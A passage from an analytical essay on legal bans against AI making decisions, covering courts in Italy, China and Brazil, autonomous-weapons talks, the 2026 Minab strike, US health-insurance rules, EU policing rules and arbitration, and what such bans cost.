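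So most of the reasons for banning machine sentencing, taken alone, support only something milder than a ban. The exception is the public's claim to have a person answer for punishment. That seems a respectable reason for a ban in criminal courts, but a weak one in almost any other setting where people can choose for themselves whether a human decides.

### What a ban covers and how long it should last

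A ban on AI making the decision still allows AI advice. A judge may read a program's proposed sentence as long as she sets the sentence herself, so the ban's effect depends on whether her involvement is meaningful. A ban on AI advice goes further, because the judge may not see the proposal. This keeps her from starting with the program's number in mind, but it may also deprive her of useful help, such as a warning that she has counted a conviction twice.

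Bans also differ in what would make them unnecessary. Suppose a legislature forbids automated refusals of disability benefit because the program wrongly refuses 500 claimants in 10,000, while human officers wrongly refuse only 300. If the next version wrongly refuses 200, that reason for the ban no longer applies. A ban based on error rates should therefore state the rate that would end it and set a date for checking whether the program has reached it. A ban based on answerability or solidarity needs no such date, but its supporters have to accept that it may sometimes produce worse decisions. Lawmakers often give both kinds of reason at once, which makes it hard to tell what evidence would change their minds.

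### Courts

Italy has one of the clearest bans on AI deciding court cases. When courts use AI, Article 15 of *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132* (2025) reserves for the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on what the court orders. The law took effect on 10 October 2025, according to Bokszczanin-Gołaś. In Italy, "magistrate" covers prosecutors as well as judges, which matters because prosecutors' choices can largely determine a sentence.

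Article 14 extends a similar rule to public administration. Officials may use AI only to support their work, and a person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible. An Italian disability claimant therefore seems entitled to a human decision without asking for one. The article makes no exception for simple cases, so it may well also require a human decision on a parking fine, even though the driver gains very little from it.

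China's ban is the most explicit about future technology. Article 5 of *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by the Supreme People's Court, forbids AI from replacing the judge in any case, "disregarding technology advancement". Judges may use its output only as a reference, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it. The Opinions were still the principal guidance on judicial AI in August 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated that AI must stay "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). He also warned that relying on algorithms could make judgments less fair. His warning is partly about outcomes, but the ban as worded would still apply if the software improved.

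The same Opinions encourage courts to develop software that warns when a judgment departs from the usual standards, and they let supervisors use AI results as a reference. A judge may then have to justify herself to a superior if she rejects the program's suggestion, but probably not if she follows it. This gives her a reason to follow it, even though the decision is formally hers.

Brazil regulates the tools in more detail. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts, adopted *Resolução nº 615* in March 2025, and it took effect that July. Article 10 bans systems whose results people can't review or that leave the user completely dependent on them. It also forbids courts to base rulings on AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's personality, characteristics or behaviour. This second ban applies even when the AI only advises the judge, so it would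 seem to rule out the kind of risk score that a Wisconsin court consulted before sentencing Eric Loomis.

Judges may use generative AI, including tools they subscribe to privately when their court provides none. When a judge uses a private tool, the resolution forbids her to let the model decide without her guidance, checking and review, and she remains fully responsible for the decision. If a model helped write the ruling, the court's internal system must record this for statistics and possible audits, but the judge can choose whether to mention it in the ruling. A convicted man might therefore never learn that a model drafted the reasons for his sentence, so he wouldn't know to ask the judge how much of the reasoning was hers.

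### Lethal force

Someone about to be hit by a weapon can't opt out or appeal. If people have any right to have a human decide whether to kill them, only a ban on AI making that decision could protect it, and consent is not at issue.

No treaty contains such a prohibition. The main talks concern *lethal autonomous weapons systems*, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement among 128 states that restricts particular weapons. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the convention's review conference in Geneva to open negotiations on binding rules, but the conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to do so. Instead, governments told a group of experts to work out an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding, according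 to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so any single country can block a deal, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

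The experts' draft already contains some of the ideas behind a right to a human decision. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a passage recognising that responsibility can't be transferred to machines. The draft also requires human judgement and control, but Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected in January that the draft didn't clearly prohibit weapons that lack such control. The group also wanted the drafters to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be explainable to the people responsible for using it, and a later draft does require this. The explanation would be owed to the commander, and nobody proposes that the army also owe one to the target.

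The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any such weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. The main reason is that the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons wouldn't seriously risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. For similar reasons, it would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, might carry troops in the morning and civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

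This argument would be much weaker if sensors could reliably recognise surrender. The ICRC also fears that weapons built to target people would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Better sensors would do little to address that concern, and more accurate weapons might spread faster.

Some people also object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, regardless of whether the weapons make errors or who gets them. An ICRC expert quoted in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that such weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called the targeting of people by machines a "moral red line", according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026), though they didn't ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. It isn't obvious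 how a soldier benefits if a person rather than a machine decides to kill him, and artillery crews rarely see the people they kill. Perhaps the benefit is the chance of being spared, because a soldier who raises his hands is appealing to a person who can hold fire even when the rules would permit a shot.

Pope Leo XIV would restrict AI in a wider group of decisions. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. These categories include prison sentences but perhaps not disability claims. Requiring oversight is weaker than requiring a human decision, because a person can oversee a machine that decides. The Pope also said that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility,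 which conflicts with proposals to hold some AI systems responsible as organisations are.

### The human final decision in the Iran war

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the most disputed use of military AI in 2026, because people are supposed to have made the decisions. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February, Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) cites press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored, and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated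 Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, only slightly longer than the benefits officer has for each file. Many officers presumably shared the work, and if twenty of them worked around the clock, each would have had almost half an hour per target. Nobody outside the military knows how the time was divided. But more time wouldn't necessarily have helped. If the records still listed the school as a military building, an officer who checked the target against them would have approved it however long she took. To catch the error, she would have needed to see a recent photograph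 or receive a warning.

If a human makes the final decision, there should at least be somebody who can be asked to defend the strike. Nine months later, nobody had publicly defended it. A rule that a person must decide does very little for the families in Minab unless it also requires the military to record who approved a target and on what evidence, and to disclose this when a strike goes wrong.

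### Health insurance

Several American states forbid health insurers from letting AI refuse treatment. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since 1 January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Since 1 September 2025, Texas has barred the firms that review treatment requests from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. In Arizona, a law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent medical judgment.

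Insurers save money by refusing to cover treatment, and a program lets them refuse very cheaply. A doctor has to be paid for her time, and she could lose her licence over a bad refusal. This explains these laws better than the reasons for banning machine sentencing do, because insurers don't act in the public's name and patients who appeal often win.

A doctor who is required to make the decision may still not read the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a sorting program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it was accurate, the refusals were formally doctors' decisions, so a law that only required a doctor to decide would not have prevented them. Arizona tries to address this problem by requiring an individual review, but someone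 still has to measure how long the reviews take.

These bans apply only to unfavourable decisions, so a program may still approve treatment at once, which makes the bans fairly cheap to comply with. KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage can be used to estimate how many doctors a similar national rule might require, although the state bans don't cover those plans, which are governed by federal law. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each refusal and had 1,500 hours a year for the work, about 460 doctors could review them all. The true number would be higher, because doctors would also review requests that they went on to approve, but it would still be small for an industry of this size.

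A ban on machine diagnosis would be much harder to defend. Shany notes that people could invoke the human right to the "highest attainable standard" of health to demand AI that performs better than a doctor. Italy's 2025 law provides for a national AI platform that gives doctors only non-binding suggestions. This is sensible as long as doctors catch the platform's mistakes. If doctors came to overrule it wrongly more often than rightly, patients' health would suffer to preserve a process few of them care about, since someone with a tumour mainly wants the scan read correctly.

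### Policing

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime. The police may not use such a system even to advise an experienced officer who would treat its score with caution.

The Act's preamble bases this ban on the presumption of innocence and says people should be judged on what they have actually done. Its examples of facts that aren't enough by themselves include someone's nationality, debts and type of car. The ban would apply even if a program could predict burglary fairly well from such facts. It therefore rests on process grounds, and is close to the objection that statistical evidence punishes people for resembling others.

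However, it doesn't require a human decision. An officer who stops young men because of the cars they drive does much the same thing without a computer, and the AI Act doesn't apply to him. Other laws may, but the comparison suggests that the wrong lies more in the kind of evidence used than in whether a person or a machine weighs it.

The ban is also narrow. The word "solely" allows a system that combines a profile with other information, and the article exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The exemption seems right when the police want help comparing a suspect's fingerprint. But a police force could try to avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile, much as an agency can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person's signature to an automated decision.

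### What bans on machine judges cost

Banning AI from deciding court cases has a serious drawback where people already wait years for a hearing, because judges must clear the backlog themselves. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that Shenzhen's 1,173 judges handle more than 700,000 cases a year, or about 600 each. Even at that pace, 10,000 extra judges working only on Brazil's backlog of 100 million cases would need nearly 17 years to clear it.

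AI can shorten this without deciding anything. In Shenzhen, it cut the time to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. If every case needs one such document, each judge would save about 550 hours a year, more than a quarter of a normal working year. Judges may save less than this if clerks used to do some of the work. Judges also need time to read the drafts, because if they approve them unread, AI is in effect making the decision despite the ban.

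Many of the waiting cases don't involve punishment. Suppose two companies disagree over a €20,000 invoice, and both would rather have a program's ruling tomorrow than a judge's in four years. Both are free to refuse, the money can be repaid if the ruling is wrong, and the public has little stake in who is right. Italy's rule would still prevent a court from letting the program decide. A narrower ban could cover criminal sentences and disputes over children, while allowing the parties in ordinary commercial cases to agree to a program's ruling.

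Companies can already have an AI draft the decision in some disputes through *arbitration*, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. The program analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. Some countries wouldn't let the AI decide alone. France's code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, even if both sides want a machine.

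That rule is hard to justify for two construction firms with lawyers. The state has some stake, because its courts enforce awards against a party that refuses to pay, but the courts can check that both sides agreed and had a fair chance to present their case. The rule makes more sense for a tenant or a phone customer who accepted AI arbitration in the small print of a contract. She agreed before she had a dispute, probably without noticing, and the company chose the program. Requiring fresh consent from both sides after the dispute arises would protect her and still let the construction firms use AI arbitration.

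The most serious objection to a ban is that people may die because of it. Suppose human-controlled attacks wrongly hit civilians in 30 strikes out of 1,000, and autonomous weapons would do so in 20. A ban would then result in ten more wrongful strikes per thousand, and it would be little comfort to the victims' families that a person had made the decision. Nobody has reliable figures like these for real wars. The comparison also holds only if the number of strikes stays the same. If autonomous weapons led militaries to attack twice as many targets, they would wrongly hit civilians in 40 strikes instead of 30, despite being more accurate.

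The objection that a ban gives up accuracy is weaker for prison sentences, because a seven-year sentence may be no more accurate than a six-year one. It is stronger for parole. If a program predicted violence much better than a parole board, keeping the board would mean that some people died who would otherwise have lived, and that some harmless prisoners stayed in prison. The public can reasonably accept a small amount of this harm to keep a person answerable for who goes free, but a large amount would be much harder to defend to the victims, who never had a choice about who decided.
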